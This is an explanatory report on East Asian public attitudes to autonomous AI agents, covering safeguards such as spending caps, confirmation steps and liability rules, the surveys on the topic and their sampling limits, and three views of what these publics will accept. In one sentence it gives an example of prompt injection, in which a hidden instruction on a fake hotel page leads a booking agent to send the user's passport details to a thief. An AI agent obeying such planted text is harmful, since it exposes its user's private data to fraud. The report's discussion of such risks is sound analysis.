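# How East Asian publics weigh convenience against risk in autonomous AI agents

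## What AI agents and safeguards are, and who has asked the public about them

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that uses tools, accounts or devices to carry out a multi-step task for a person, without the person approving every step. Agents buy goods, book travel, send messages and run software. They save people time and effort, but a mistake or fraud can cost money or expose private information before anyone notices. Governments and companies in mainland China, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan now have to decide how tightly to limit agents, which depends partly on what the public will accept. People may resent rules that make agents slow to use, but they may also abandon agents, or turn against the companies behind them, if nothing protects them from losses.

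Pollsters have asked these five publics about AI in general for several years. Questions about agents are newer, and companies that sell related services paid for most of them.

### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot replies with text, while an AI agent can also carry out the task. For example, a woman in Taipei might want to spend three nights in Seoul in March, with NT$30,000 (about US$920) for the whole trip. A chatbot could suggest flights, a few districts to stay in and perhaps a budget, but she would still have to open the airline's website, type in her passport number and pay. An agent could do that part too. It usually runs on the same kind of language model as the chatbot, but software connects the model to tools such as a web browser, her calendar and a stored payment card. The model writes an instruction for one of the tools, the software carries it out and returns the result, and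 the model writes the next instruction. This repeats until the agent has booked the trip or something interrupts it.

As of late 2026, agents can work for hours on multi-step tasks, such as writing and running software or finding, booking and paying for travel, but they still make mistakes. Mastercard (2026) announced in March that an agent had completed a real version of one leg of the Seoul trip by searching for, booking and paying for a car from Incheon airport to a hotel in Gwanghwamun, in central Seoul. Mastercard has since completed similar live payments in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A payment company and its partners staged these transactions, so they are good evidence that the technology works but don't indicate whether travellers want this service.

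Delegation means handing an agent a task, including some or all of the decisions in it. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026), a study by the consulting firm Accenture, distinguishes several levels of delegation. In task execution, the agent follows a specific instruction, such as buying a seat on a flight the traveller has already picked. In delegated decision-making, the agent picks the flight and hotel within the traveller's budget, and she approves the choice before any payment; Accenture's example is a family holiday for under $2,000. In autonomous purchasing, the agent picks and pays within limits she set beforehand.

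The same study scores how much people would delegate at each stage of a purchase. A respondent scores 3 for leaving the stage entirely to the agent, 2 for letting the agent work alone but checking before it acts, 1 for working on it together and 0 for keeping the agent out. The average is divided by 3 to give a score between 0 and 1. This makes it easy to rank the stages, but it hides how divided people are. A public split evenly between handing over payment completely and refusing to would score 0.5, and so would one split evenly between checking each payment and working alongside the agent. A government considering a compulsory check before payment would face very different politics in those two places.

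### Where each safeguard acts

A safeguard is a rule or design feature that limits what an agent can do or makes someone answerable for what it does. Several safeguards can apply at different points in the same trip.

The traveller sets permission limits and spending limits before the agent starts. A permission limit might let the agent read her calendar but not her email. A spending limit caps what it can pay. RetailWire quotes Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, imagining an agent allowed to spend up to $1,500 on any airline that gets the customer from one place to another. In the Taipei example, the cap would be NT$30,000, perhaps with a lower cap for the hotel so that an expensive room does not use up the money for the flight home.

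When an agent deals with other parties, they need to know what it is. An identity check establishes which agent is making the booking and which person authorised it. The Paypers' *Mastercard completes live agentic transaction in Hong Kong with HSBC and DBS* reports that Mastercard's system gave the agent in the Hong Kong payment its own token, a digital code that distinguishes it from other agents. Disclosure means telling people that they are dealing with AI or that AI was used. If the agent writes to the hotel to ask for a late check-in, a disclosure rule would require it to say that the message comes from an AI system.

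The next step is payment, where the agent usually has a confirmation step, meaning it must stop and ask the user before it acts. In the Hong Kong case, the customer had to consent before the purchase went through, and confirmed it with a passkey, a login credential that a phone or computer stores in place of a password. An agent that asks separately before booking the flight, hotel and car lets the traveller catch errors early, but leaves her with a fair amount of the work. She saves time if it asks only once, with the whole itinerary on the screen, but she may miss a wrong date.

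The traveller may also want to stop the agent halfway. In a survey of Americans, YouGov asked likely users about a "financial panic button" that halts the AI's activity. Stopping an agent is simpler than undoing what it has already done. The traveller can cancel a refundable room, but nobody can recall a passport number once the agent has sent it to the wrong place.

Suppose the agent books a nonrefundable flight for April instead of March. An activity log, which records what the user asked for and what the agent did, would show whether she typed the wrong month or the agent misread it. Mastercard promotes a version of this called "verifiable intent", a tamper-resistant record of what the customer authorised. Access to a human means she can take the problem to a person at the airline or the agent's provider, not only to another automated system. Liability rules determine whether the loss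 falls on her, the agent's provider, the card company or the airline. The log is of limited use to her if the law always puts the loss on her.

Confirmation steps and some identity checks take up the traveller's time on every trip, including the many on which nothing goes wrong. Logs and liability rules take up almost none of it, although companies may pass on the expense through higher prices. A public that dislikes delay could therefore still support strict liability, and a government cannot learn which kind of protection people want from a survey that asks only whether they want "more protection".

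### What surveys count as convenience and as risk

Most of these surveys treat convenience as whatever benefit respondents report or expect. In *AI could increasingly take over decision‑making from humans* (2026), a release from the accounting and consulting firm EY, the main advantages respondents cited were faster service and lower costs. In a Mastercard survey in Taiwan, reported in Focus Taiwan's *Around 70% of Taiwanese use AI agents on weekly basis* (2026), the benefit was shopping efficiency. The surveys did not time people doing a task, such as booking a trip, with and without an agent, so they measure an impression of ease. That may still be the right measure if the impression drives use.

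Perceived risk is also loosely defined. An economist would multiply the chance of a loss by its size, so a one in 1,000 chance of losing NT$30,000 costs NT$30 on average. Surveys seldom ask for either figure. They usually ask whether people worry about a particular harm, or would be comfortable letting AI do a particular thing. Visa's *74% of Asia Pacific Consumers Already Use AI to Shop* (2026), for example, reports how many people are reluctant to share personal or payment information with AI systems. Someone may worry a great deal about a harm that is rare or easy to put right. Past harm is a separate measure. *Four in Ten Greater China Consumers Report Negative Experiences* (2026), from the identity-verification company Sumsub, counts people who said they had suffered unintended actions, unauthorised purchases, data leaks, fraud or a compromised account in connection with agents.

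All the harms on Sumsub's list fall on the user. In the Seoul trip, for example, a hidden instruction on a fake hotel page could lead the agent to send the woman's passport details to a thief. Other harms fall on people who never chose to use an agent. If her agent reserves rooms in six hotels and cancels five at the last minute, the hotels lose money. If agents take over most bookings, staff at travel agencies may lose their jobs. Safeguards aimed at one kind of harm may do little about the other. For example, a cap on the agent's spending protects the traveller's savings but doesn't help the travel agency.

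Surveys about AI in general tend to focus on harm to society. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports on a 37-country survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, that covered jobs and economic inequality. A June 2026 poll by the research company Public First, described in GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, found fears of job losses, misuse and loss of human control over advanced systems. Other questions don't separate different kinds of concern. In a 2025 survey reported in *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. A respondent in Osaka who answered "more concerned" may have been worried about her bank account or her son's job.

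People distinguish between worry for themselves and worry for others when an interviewer lets them explain their answers. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes 48 test interviews that the polling company held in late 2025. One British participant was "not so worried for myself" but worried about jobs, especially for people early in their careers. Gallup had asked whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried about the future, but participants objected to choosing so often that it switched to separate yes-or-no questions about each feeling. The interviews are a warning about question design, but none took place in East Asia, so they don't show what people there think.

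### Who has asked, and what they meant by an agent

EY, Accenture, Sumsub and Mastercard have all asked about AI that acts for people, but not about the same thing. EY (2026) asked about systems that act without human intervention, including self-driving vehicles and taxis as well as agents that buy products. Sumsub asked whether people had delegated actions to agents. The Mastercard survey in Taiwan counted ordinary use of ChatGPT and Gemini as use of "AI agents". Focus Taiwan reported that nearly 70% of people in Taiwan use agents at least once a week, while Sumsub found that 20% of its respondents there had delegated actions to one in the first quarter of 2026. The different definitions probably explain most of that gap.

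Respondents are unsure of the definition too. Fewer than half of Sumsub's respondents could tell agents from other forms of AI. Gallup's interviewees mostly took "AI" to mean chatbots. An abstract definition confused them more than it helped, so Gallup chose one that names common uses and specific tools. Respondents would likewise learn more from a description of the Seoul booking, with the payment spelled out, than from the word "agent".

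The broader surveys have larger samples but contain less about delegation. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The polling company Ipsos (2026) ran a 21-country survey for Google that included Japan and South Korea. Ipsos also publishes an annual AI Monitor, whose 2026 edition covers mainland China, Japan and South Korea. The set of countries in the AI Monitor has changed over time, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so a change in its global average from one year to the next may reflect which countries were added or dropped.

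The Asian Barometer, an academic survey of political attitudes, has covered all five societies, but it cannot replace a survey about agents. Its most recent complete round across the five ended in January 2021, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The round after that has no fieldwork date for mainland China. The current round's published schedule lists Japan, South Korea and Taiwan from 2026 and Hong Kong from 2028, but not the mainland, and does not indicate any questions about AI. The survey is useful here as evidence about trust in government and other institutions.

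| Survey | Mainland China | Hong Kong | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan | Fieldwork | Sample | Method | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **About agents** | | | | | | | | | |
| EY | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Published March 2026 | 18,152 in 23 markets | Quotas; internet users only in mainland China and Japan | EY |
| Wright and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | 7–22 January 2026 | 25,590 in 16 countries | Online | Accenture |
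| Sumsub | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | April 2026 | 1,050 in total | Fieldwork by Blackbox, a research company | Sumsub |
| Mastercard Taiwan, in Focus Taiwan | – | – | – | – | Yes | 1–10 June 2026 | 1,000 aged 18–65 | Online, in proportion to regional population | Mastercard |
| **About AI in general** | | | | | | | | | |
| Ipsos AI Monitor | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | 2026 | 23,216 in 30 countries (2025 edition) | Mainly online panels | Ipsos |
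| Ipsos for Google | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | 22 September–10 October 2025 | About 1,000 per country | Online panels and river sampling | Google |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | November 2024–January 2025 | Over 48,000 in 47 countries | Online panels | University of Melbourne and KPMG |
| Poushter and colleagues | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | 8 January–26 April 2025 | 28,333 outside the US | Telephone in Japan and South Korea | Pew |
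| **About politics** | | | | | | | | | |
| Asian Barometer, wave 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | July 2018–January 2021 | Separate sample in each society | Probability samples, mainly face to face | Academic bodies |

None of the agent surveys in the table covers all five societies. EY's is the only one that includes South Korea, and it leaves out Taiwan, so any comparison of those two publics on agents has to rely on different companies' questions. Hong Kong has more coverage than its size might suggest. Marketing-Interactive's *HK shoppers trust AI more than best friends for purchases* reports that Accenture interviewed 755 people there. Marketing-Interactive also reported that the payments company Adyen surveyed another 1,026 about AI and shopping.

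### Samples and sponsors

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew's telephone surveys in Japan and South Korea use this method. Interviewers call numbers drawn at random, so people who have never used a chatbot can be included. Random selection also lets statisticians estimate the error due to chance. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual margin of error is at most about 1/√*n*, or roughly 3 percentage points for 1,000 people and 5 points for 350. Sumsub would have had 350 people in each of its three societies if Blackbox split the sample evenly. A five-point gap between Hong Kong and Taiwan could then be due to chance, even if respondents had been selected at random.

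An online panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys online. River sampling, which Ipsos used in part for Google, recruits people through links and advertisements they see while browsing. Both are quick and cheap, and pollsters usually set quotas so that the sample matches the population on age, gender and region. Quotas cannot correct for traits that nobody measured. People who join survey panels are probably more at ease online than others their age, and so more likely to let software book a trip. EY describes its approach as random stratified sampling, but it also used quotas, and it cautions that its results for mainland China and Japan represent internet users, not the general population. The Mastercard survey in Taiwan excluded people over 65. Accenture tested some ideas further on a synthetic panel, which does not measure public opinion because software generates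 the answers that people might give.

None of the agent surveys in the table reports using a probability sample, in which every adult has a known chance of selection, and the surveys that did use one did not ask about agents. The available figures for delegation are therefore probably too high. They are more useful for comparing tasks within one survey, such as booking a hotel and moving savings, than for estimating how many people in a society would let an agent do either. Societies are also hard to compare because people's habits in answering surveys and their willingness to give a frank opinion vary from place to place.

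Sponsorship matters because a vendor chooses the questions, the definition of an agent and which results to publicize. Sumsub asked whether verifying agents would raise people's confidence, and announced its own agent-verification product in the same release. The question mentioned no price or delay for verification, so respondents could agree without considering any drawbacks. Accenture reports how many people would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase, but someone who trusts neither could still answer "yes". A payment company gains from evidence that people are eager to shop through agents and also from evidence that they are afraid to do so without secure payments, so bias could run in either direction. The findings that deserve most weight are those that suit the sponsor least, such as the small share of Accenture's respondents who would let an agent choose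 and pay entirely by itself.

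## Three views of what East Asian publics will accept

Suppose a poll in Seoul finds that most people worry about AI agents and that many of them use one anyway. A minister deciding on safeguards could interpret that result in three ways. The convenience view is that the worry matters little, because people will trade safety for ease. The assurance view is that the worry is keeping away a larger group who would use agents if they felt protected. The state-led view is that neither the worry nor the enthusiasm matters much, because ministries and large platforms will decide what agents can do and the public will adapt.

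Few people hold any of these views in a pure form, and some organisations have supplied arguments for more than one. The differences are easiest to see in responses to a proposed rule that would require confirmation before an agent pays for anything.

### The convenience view

An agent benefits its user immediately. The woman in Taipei who leaves her Seoul booking to an agent has her evening free. The harms are rare and often slow to appear. If a thief gets her passport number, she may not find out for months, and she may never connect the theft with the agent. Most bookings go well, so each trip makes the next one feel safer. People will therefore resist, ignore or work around any safeguard that slows an agent down, so governments should rely on protections that work in the background.

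EY has made this argument about agents most directly. Its *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) contrasts people's fears about AI with their use of it, and concludes that their concerns "are not slowing adoption". EY's *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026) attributes the growth less to trust than to familiarity. It argues that people grew comfortable with AI through route planning and customer support, which makes it easier to let AI buy things. EY counts mainland China, Hong Kong and South Korea among eight "pioneer" markets, which it says stand out for their hands-on experience. But it picked those markets partly for their high use of AI and positive feelings about it, so the finding that use and comfort go together there is partly a result of the selection.

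Some academic work supports this view too. Gillespie and colleagues found that expected benefits influenced trust in AI much more than concern about risk did. They offer this as one reason people use AI despite their worries.

Robin Li, the chief executive of the Chinese search company Baidu, put it more bluntly in 2018, when he told a forum in Beijing that Chinese people were less sensitive about privacy and were often willing to "trade privacy for convenience, for safety, for efficiency", according to Sixth Tone's *Are Chinese People 'Less Sensitive' About Privacy?* (2018). Internet users reacted angrily, and one called the remark shameless. A Beijing News commentary in China Daily's *Online trade of users' privacy for convenience too one-sided* (2018) complained of too much convenience and too little privacy. This anger doesn't refute Li, because people can give up privacy for convenience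 even if they resent doing so.

A better objection is that some of them may not think they have a choice. *Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021), an online survey of China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, found that acceptance of facial recognition was generally highest in China, which seems to support Li. But Biometric Update's *Study finds factors behind a society's acceptance of biometric surveillance* describes research in which people in China voiced helplessness or resignation, and expected companies and the government to collect their data whatever they did. One said the information had leaked before facial recognition arrived. People who believe this don't think they have any privacy left to trade, so their acceptance is weak evidence of how much they value convenience.

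The convenience view predicts that a compulsory confirmation step would be popular in polls but work badly in practice. People would approve payments without reading them, give blanket permission in advance if the law allowed it, or switch to a foreign agent that didn't ask. Whether the step is worthwhile depends on how carefully people check. Suppose one payment in 1,000 would wrongly cost the traveller NT$30,000, and each confirmation takes her 30 seconds. Over 1,000 payments, she would spend a little more than eight hours confirming. If she were certain to catch the error, she would save about NT$3,600 for each hour spent, which most people would consider a good return. If she had only a 14% chance of catching it, the expected saving would fall to about NT$500 an hour.

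The 14% comes from software work. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. The researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers caught it. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most such requests with an automated check. People may also read a request for money more carefully than a line of code. Anthropic also found that users rejected 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the agent's plans. The traveller might therefore do better to check a whole itinerary once than to approve the flight, hotel and car separately.

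Careless approval would suggest that a confirmation step protects people poorly, but it wouldn't prove that they don't want protection. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue and pressure to deliver. EY's own report includes a similar qualification. Its design specialist Peter Neufeld argues that people "don't resist autonomy, they resist losing control", and EY advises companies to let users review, override and opt out. EY therefore agrees with the convenience view about why people start using agents, but doesn't share its pessimism about safeguards.

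The convenience view would be hard to defend if people chose a slower agent over a fast one because it checked with them, and were still reading the checks months later. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent do something in between. The technology news site The Decoder reports that they let it run without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but also interrupt it more often. They appear to have replaced one kind of control with another that takes less of their time.

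### The assurance view

An agent with a traveller's card and passport numbers can cause a loss that she doesn't expect and can't reverse. She will let it act for her only if she is confident that it will do the task properly, or that someone else will pay if it doesn't. She can't inspect the software, so her confidence has to come from something else, such as a check she controls, a certificate or a law on refunds. If this is right, safeguards increase the use of agents, and a government that weakens safeguards to speed up adoption will slow it down.

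Sumsub, which sells agent verification, makes a limited version of this argument in *Building Trust as AI Agents Take Hold* (2026). The company accepts that convenience may drive first use, but argues that trust determines whether people keep using agents for riskier tasks, such as payments and account changes.

The Japanese government has reasoned in much the same way. Its *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) describes making AI safe and trustworthy as essential to "dispel public anxiety" and get people to try it. A government panel had already described one way to do this in the AI Strategic Council and AI Institutional Study Group's *Interim Report*. The state would offer incentives to companies that obtained a safety certificate. More companies would then get certified, citizens would use AI with greater peace of mind, and the market would grow. Officials who want more people to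 use AI have their own reason to like this argument, because it means they don't have to choose between protection and growth.

*Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994) offers a more general theory, which separates trust from assurance. Trust is a tendency to think well of a possible partner when you have incomplete information about them. Assurance is the belief that the partner's incentives will make them cooperate. A traveller relies on trust if she thinks a guesthouse owner has an honest face, and has assurance if she knows the owner would lose a licence for cheating her. In a survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents, the Americans were more trusting of people in general, while the Japanese saw more use in dealing with others through personal relations.

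The theory is closely associated with the Japanese psychologist Toshio Yamagishi. The Conversation's *Are some cultures less trusting than others?* reports a later comparison in which Japanese people were more willing than British people to make costly commitments when these reduced their financial risk. If the same habit extends to software, people in Japan may accept some delay or expense for a safer agent. Whether it does is very uncertain, because both studies concerned relations between people. They also can't show whether people in Taiwan or South Korea would behave like people in Japan.

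Gillespie and colleagues provide the broadest evidence about AI. They used a statistical model to estimate how strongly several beliefs predict trust in AI when the others stay constant. A coefficient of zero would mean no relationship. The coefficient was 0.62 for institutions, 0.23 for expected benefits and −0.08 for perceived risks. Trust in turn predicted acceptance of AI, with a coefficient of 0.43. Each belief also had a direct link to acceptance, which was 0.17 for institutions and 0.22 for benefits. The total effects on acceptance are therefore:

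- Institutions: 0.17 + (0.62 × 0.43) ≈ 0.44
- Benefits: 0.22 + (0.23 × 0.43) ≈ 0.32

Institutions matter most for both trust and acceptance, but their lead over benefits is much smaller for acceptance. If the use of agents depends more on acceptance than on trust, the model also gives the convenience view a good deal of support.

The "institutions" measure also combines the belief that current laws make AI safe with confidence that governments, companies and universities will use AI in the public interest. A government would want to separate the two. A person could score fairly well by trusting the government while knowing nothing about its rules. And because the survey asked about everything at once, the influence could run the other way, with people who already like AI being more willing to believe that the law makes it safe.

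Research on delegation suggests the same, though most of it comes from outside the region. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) cites earlier work in which trust correlated more strongly than motivation, difficulty or risk with people's willingness to delegate to AI. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), 289 American adults considered 45 everyday and work scenarios. Those who trusted the AI more wanted more automation, but so did those who expected to save money. In their written answers, people were often happy for AI to do a large part of a task as long as they kept oversight, approval or the final decision.

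If the assurance view is right, then, a compulsory confirmation step would bring in new users, especially for expensive purchases, and support for it would last. However, a confirmation step gives the user control, while Yamagishi's kind of assurance comes from the other party's incentives. A rule that makes the agent's provider refund wrongful payments would supply that assurance. Someone who holds the assurance view could consistently oppose confirmation for small payments and still insist on refunds for all wrongful ones.

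A poor confirmation step might even backfire. *Delegating or Doing?* also describes a study of tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. People could inspect the agent's plan and step in. The agents were useful when the plan was good and people stayed involved, but trust fell easily when a plan only looked plausible.

To test the assurance view properly, a company or regulator would need to offer the same agent to two similar groups, with a protection for only one of them, and count how many people in each group let it make payments. If the protection didn't increase that number, the view's main claim would fail. Surveys are a weaker test when they don't mention what people would have to give up for the protection.

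### The state-led view

Ministries write the rules for agents, and platforms choose the settings. Both want to spread agents for their own reasons, including economic growth, labour shortages and competition with other countries. Most people take the agent that comes with an app they already use, get used to how it works, and tell pollsters they accept it. If this account is right, a government can adopt almost any safeguard, or none, provided it avoids a scandal large enough to anger people who normally pay no attention.

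Governments seldom state this view plainly, but their plans can imply it. In late 2025 the Government of Japan acknowledged that the public did not yet actively use AI in daily life and work. A draft of its plan set a target of raising the share of the public that used AI to 50% and eventually to 80%, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct* (2025). By July 2026 ministers had become more ambitious. In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), they aim for almost all citizens to use AI routinely, with agents at the core of the effort. They describe the introduction of agents as directly linked to national strength, and want to redesign regulations and institutions to suit. Japanese officials set their target before most people used AI regularly, whereas the convenience view holds that people adopt agents because they are easy and officials try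 to keep up.

Public opinion does appear in the official reasoning. The Government of Japan's outline of its AI Act lists citizens' concern about AI as one reason for a new law, along with the country's slow progress in developing and using the technology. The *Interim Report* cites a survey in which a large majority wanted regulation. Yet CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes Japan as "hitting the brakes" on regulation. On the state-led view, public concern helped put a law on the agenda, and officials then decided its contents. A critic of that view could reply that there might have been no law without the concern.

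Platforms matter even more to this argument in mainland China. Sumsub cites a report that Tencent is testing an agent inside WeChat, which has more than 1.4 billion users. If Tencent releases it to the public, hundreds of millions of people could find it in the app they already use to message and shop. Tencent would decide how often the agent asked for permission, within whatever limits the authorities set. Chinese authorities have already issued guidelines on agents, with an emphasis on safety and controllability. The resignation researchers found over facial recognition also fits this view, since people who expect to have no say have little reason to form strong preferences.

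Anthropic's change to its coding agent is an example from outside the region of how much a platform can decide. In August 2026 the company replaced most permission requests with its automated check for new sessions on several plans. People who had already chosen a different setting kept it, and everyone else got the new default unless they or their employer changed it. But the company also cited users' wish to avoid interruptions and evidence that many had already been switching the requests off, so a platform that sets the default may still be giving users what they want.

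The state-led view predicts that a ministry or platform will make a confirmation step compulsory where it finds this useful, and that the public will accept it. In Japan the rule might take the form of guidance or a technical standard, since officials there have dealt with AI mainly through guidelines. Public opinion would adjust afterwards, as people came to see whatever their own agents do as normal, whether or not those agents ask before paying.

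The state-led view is harder to test than the others because it can explain almost any outcome. Its supporters can say that officials shaped public opinion when a rule matches it and ignored public opinion when a rule doesn't. A fair test needs a case in which a government has committed itself to a position, public opinion turns against that position, and no other pressure has changed. If the government then gives way, the view has failed there. It could fail in Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, where voters can remove a government, and still hold in mainland China.

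### Where the views part

The views lead to different answers on seven questions. The table gives the answer that each would lead one to expect.

| Question | Convenience view | Assurance view | State-led view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How different are the five publics? | They become more alike as people gain experience with agents | They differ according to how protected people feel | They differ according to what governments and platforms have promoted |
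| Does risk tolerance explain the differences? | Partly: people who mind risk less start sooner | Only a little: cautious people delegate too when they feel covered | Only a little: what is available matters more |
| Where does delegation stop? | Where an agent no longer saves effort | At actions that are costly or hard to undo, unless something protects the user | Where the law or the platform stops it |
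| What do people do after harm? | Complain and carry on | Delegate less until protection improves | Carry on, and leave the response to officials or the platform |
| Which safeguards do they want? | Those that take no time, such as refunds | Those that give control or compensation, even at some cost | Mostly those they already have |
| Does trust in institutions replace safeguards? | Habit makes both less important | No: people trust institutions that protect them | Yes, where people are content to leave the details to the authorities |
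| Does public opinion move policy? | Yes, when people resist an inconvenient rule | Yes, when people demand protection | Only at the margins, or after a scandal |

Li and EY both support the convenience view, but they would disagree about the first two rows. Li described a lasting trait of Chinese people, which would make risk tolerance important. EY emphasises experience, which people in Osaka could acquire as easily as people in Shenzhen. Different views could also be right in different places. Manuel Garcia-Garcia of Ipsos comes close to proposing this in *The Human Side of AI Adoption in Asia*, which suggests that companies can focus on convenience in enthusiastic markets such as China, while people in more anxious markets may need explanation, reassurance and a chance for human intervention. Garcia-Garcia also warns that adoption does not necessarily mean acceptance, so high use of agents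 in China wouldn't prove that people there accept them.

A single survey can't easily show where delegation stops, because the convenience and assurance views can both explain the same limit. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students gave an agent wide freedom to find files and make plans but wanted to confirm before it sent an email. On the assurance view, they want to confirm because a sent email is hard to take back, and they will keep wanting to until something makes a mistake less serious. On the convenience view, they are less used to agents that send email, and the limit will fade with practice. Only repeated measurements of the same people could separate these explanations. Studies of harm need them too, because what people let an agent do three months after losing money matters more than what they say just after the loss.

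People who hold the assurance view disagree about the role of trust in institutions. If safeguards and trusted institutions can substitute for each other, an unpopular government needs more rules than a popular one. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* suggests low trust in authorities, a bleak economic outlook and low use of AI as possible causes of the country's pessimism about the technology. Stricter rules might help if people in Japan doubt that anyone is protecting them, but would help less if they doubt that the authorities would enforce the rules. In that case, people may value a protection they can operate themselves, such as a spending limit, more than a ministry's promise.

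## How far the five publics differ in their view of AI

In international polls, people in mainland China are among the most enthusiastic in the world about AI, while people in Japan are much less excited. South Koreans are nearly as excited as people in China, but they are also among the most likely in the world to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. These results concern AI in general, so governments can't use them to judge how people feel about an agent that books flights. Some of the differences may also come from how people answer surveys. The results still influence how officials and companies think about each public.

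### What people say about AI in general

Ipsos (2026) asked people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI made them excited. It asked separately whether such products made them nervous, so a respondent could agree with both statements or neither. In mainland China 83% were excited, compared with 74% in South Korea and 47% in Japan. Japan also had the smallest share of nervous people, at 31%, compared with 40% in both China and South Korea. The share who agreed that these products had more benefits than drawbacks was 85% in China, 67% in South Korea and 50% in Japan.

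*Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), a five-country poll by the communications company Edelman, also found that the Chinese public views AI very favourably. In China, 87% of respondents trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Edelman and Ipsos both polled people online, so their results may share a bias.

Pew's 2025 survey asked people to weigh concern against excitement, and the answers were more muted. Only 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned, the lowest share in any of the 25 countries, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Another 61% were equally concerned and excited, as were 55% of people in Japan, according to the website New Space Economy. The median share giving that answer across all the countries was 42% (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, *Concern and excitement about AI*, 2025). People who answered "equally"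 may have strong hopes and strong fears, or may have barely thought about AI. Ipsos's results suggest that South Korea has more people with strong feelings in both directions than Japan, where weak feelings are more common.

About as many South Koreans were still mainly excited about AI as mainly concerned in the 37-country Pew survey that Lippert describes, published in September 2026. *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency АПН, lists South Korea among a handful of countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned, with 21% mainly excited. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) names Israel as the only such country. South Korea's lead may have been too small to rule out chance, which would explain why only АПН counted it.

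In Japan, concern about AI is rising, and АПН attributes the increase mostly to young people. But *AI Trust Report 2026*, from the polling company Morning Consult, calls the country "a case study in AI trust takeoff". These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Morning Consult tracks trust in particular AI brands. A student could come to trust Gemini with her essays while worrying more about what AI will do to her career.

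Neither Ipsos's AI Monitor nor Pew's 2025 survey covered Taiwan or Hong Kong, but an older Pew survey included Taiwan. In 2019 and 2020, well before ChatGPT, Pew asked people in 20 places whether the development of AI had mostly been good or bad for society. Pew Research Center's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence* shows that majorities in most of the Asian publics answered "good", including 69% in South Korea, 66% in Taiwan and 65% in Japan. Those figures are too close to rank, and the small gap between South Korea and Japan is surprising given what Ipsos found later. Either the two publics' views have diverged since then, or they agree about whether AI is good for society but differ in how excited they are about it.

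Hong Kong is the hardest of the five to rank by general attitude to AI. EY's "pioneer" label is not enough evidence, because EY picked the pioneer markets partly for their enthusiasm.

### Excited about AI and worried about jobs

In Pew's 2026 survey, 76% of South Koreans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in their country over the next 20 years. TechSpot reports that only Australia matched that share, and that the median across the 37 countries was 46%. According to АПН, South Korea also had the largest share who expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, at 54%.

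Many of the people who expect these harms must also be excited. If 74% of a population is excited and 76% expects fewer jobs, the shares total 150%, so at least half the population must be in both groups. The two figures come from different samples, so "half" is a rough guide, but only a very large error in one of them would remove the overlap.

A South Korean survey helps explain how the same person can hold both opinions. The Korea Information Society Development Institute, a state research body, worked with the science ministry and nine academic associations to question 2,067 people aged 15 to 69. IANS's *AI transition to benefit S. Korean economy* (2026) reports that 65.7% expected the economy to grow in the ten years after an AI transformation. But only 41.1% thought it could improve their own and their families' lives, and 24.5% thought it could help their household finances. 71.1%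 thought it could widen the gap in wealth and pay.

At least 41% of respondents therefore expected the economy to grow but did not expect their own finances to improve. By the same arithmetic, at least 37% expected both growth and a wider gap. The result is more credible because the science ministry promotes AI and had little to gain from publishing such low hopes for household finances.

The wording of the questions also matters. Ipsos asked about products and services, which encourages people to answer as customers, while Pew asked about jobs, which encourages them to answer as workers or parents. A web designer in Busan may love using an image generator on her holiday photos but dread that it will lower her fees.

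Excitement and nervousness about AI both seem to be strongest among people who are closest to the technology. Ipsos found that across its 32 countries, people under 35 were the most likely to be excited (56%) and the most likely to be nervous (52%). Poushter and colleagues report from Pew's 2025 data that 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. But TechSpot notes from the 2026 survey that people who know more about AI are also more worried about jobs. The link between hearing about AI and being excited is only a correlation, since people may become excited because they have heard a lot about AI, or read a lot about it because it excites them.

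Park (2026), in *Young people expect AI to replace desired jobs within 5 years*, reports that more than half of young South Korean job seekers and workers think AI is likely to replace or reduce the need for workers in the jobs they want. The fear was strong among office workers in finance and information technology. Hiring was in a slump at the time, so some respondents may be blaming AI for a job market that was already poor.

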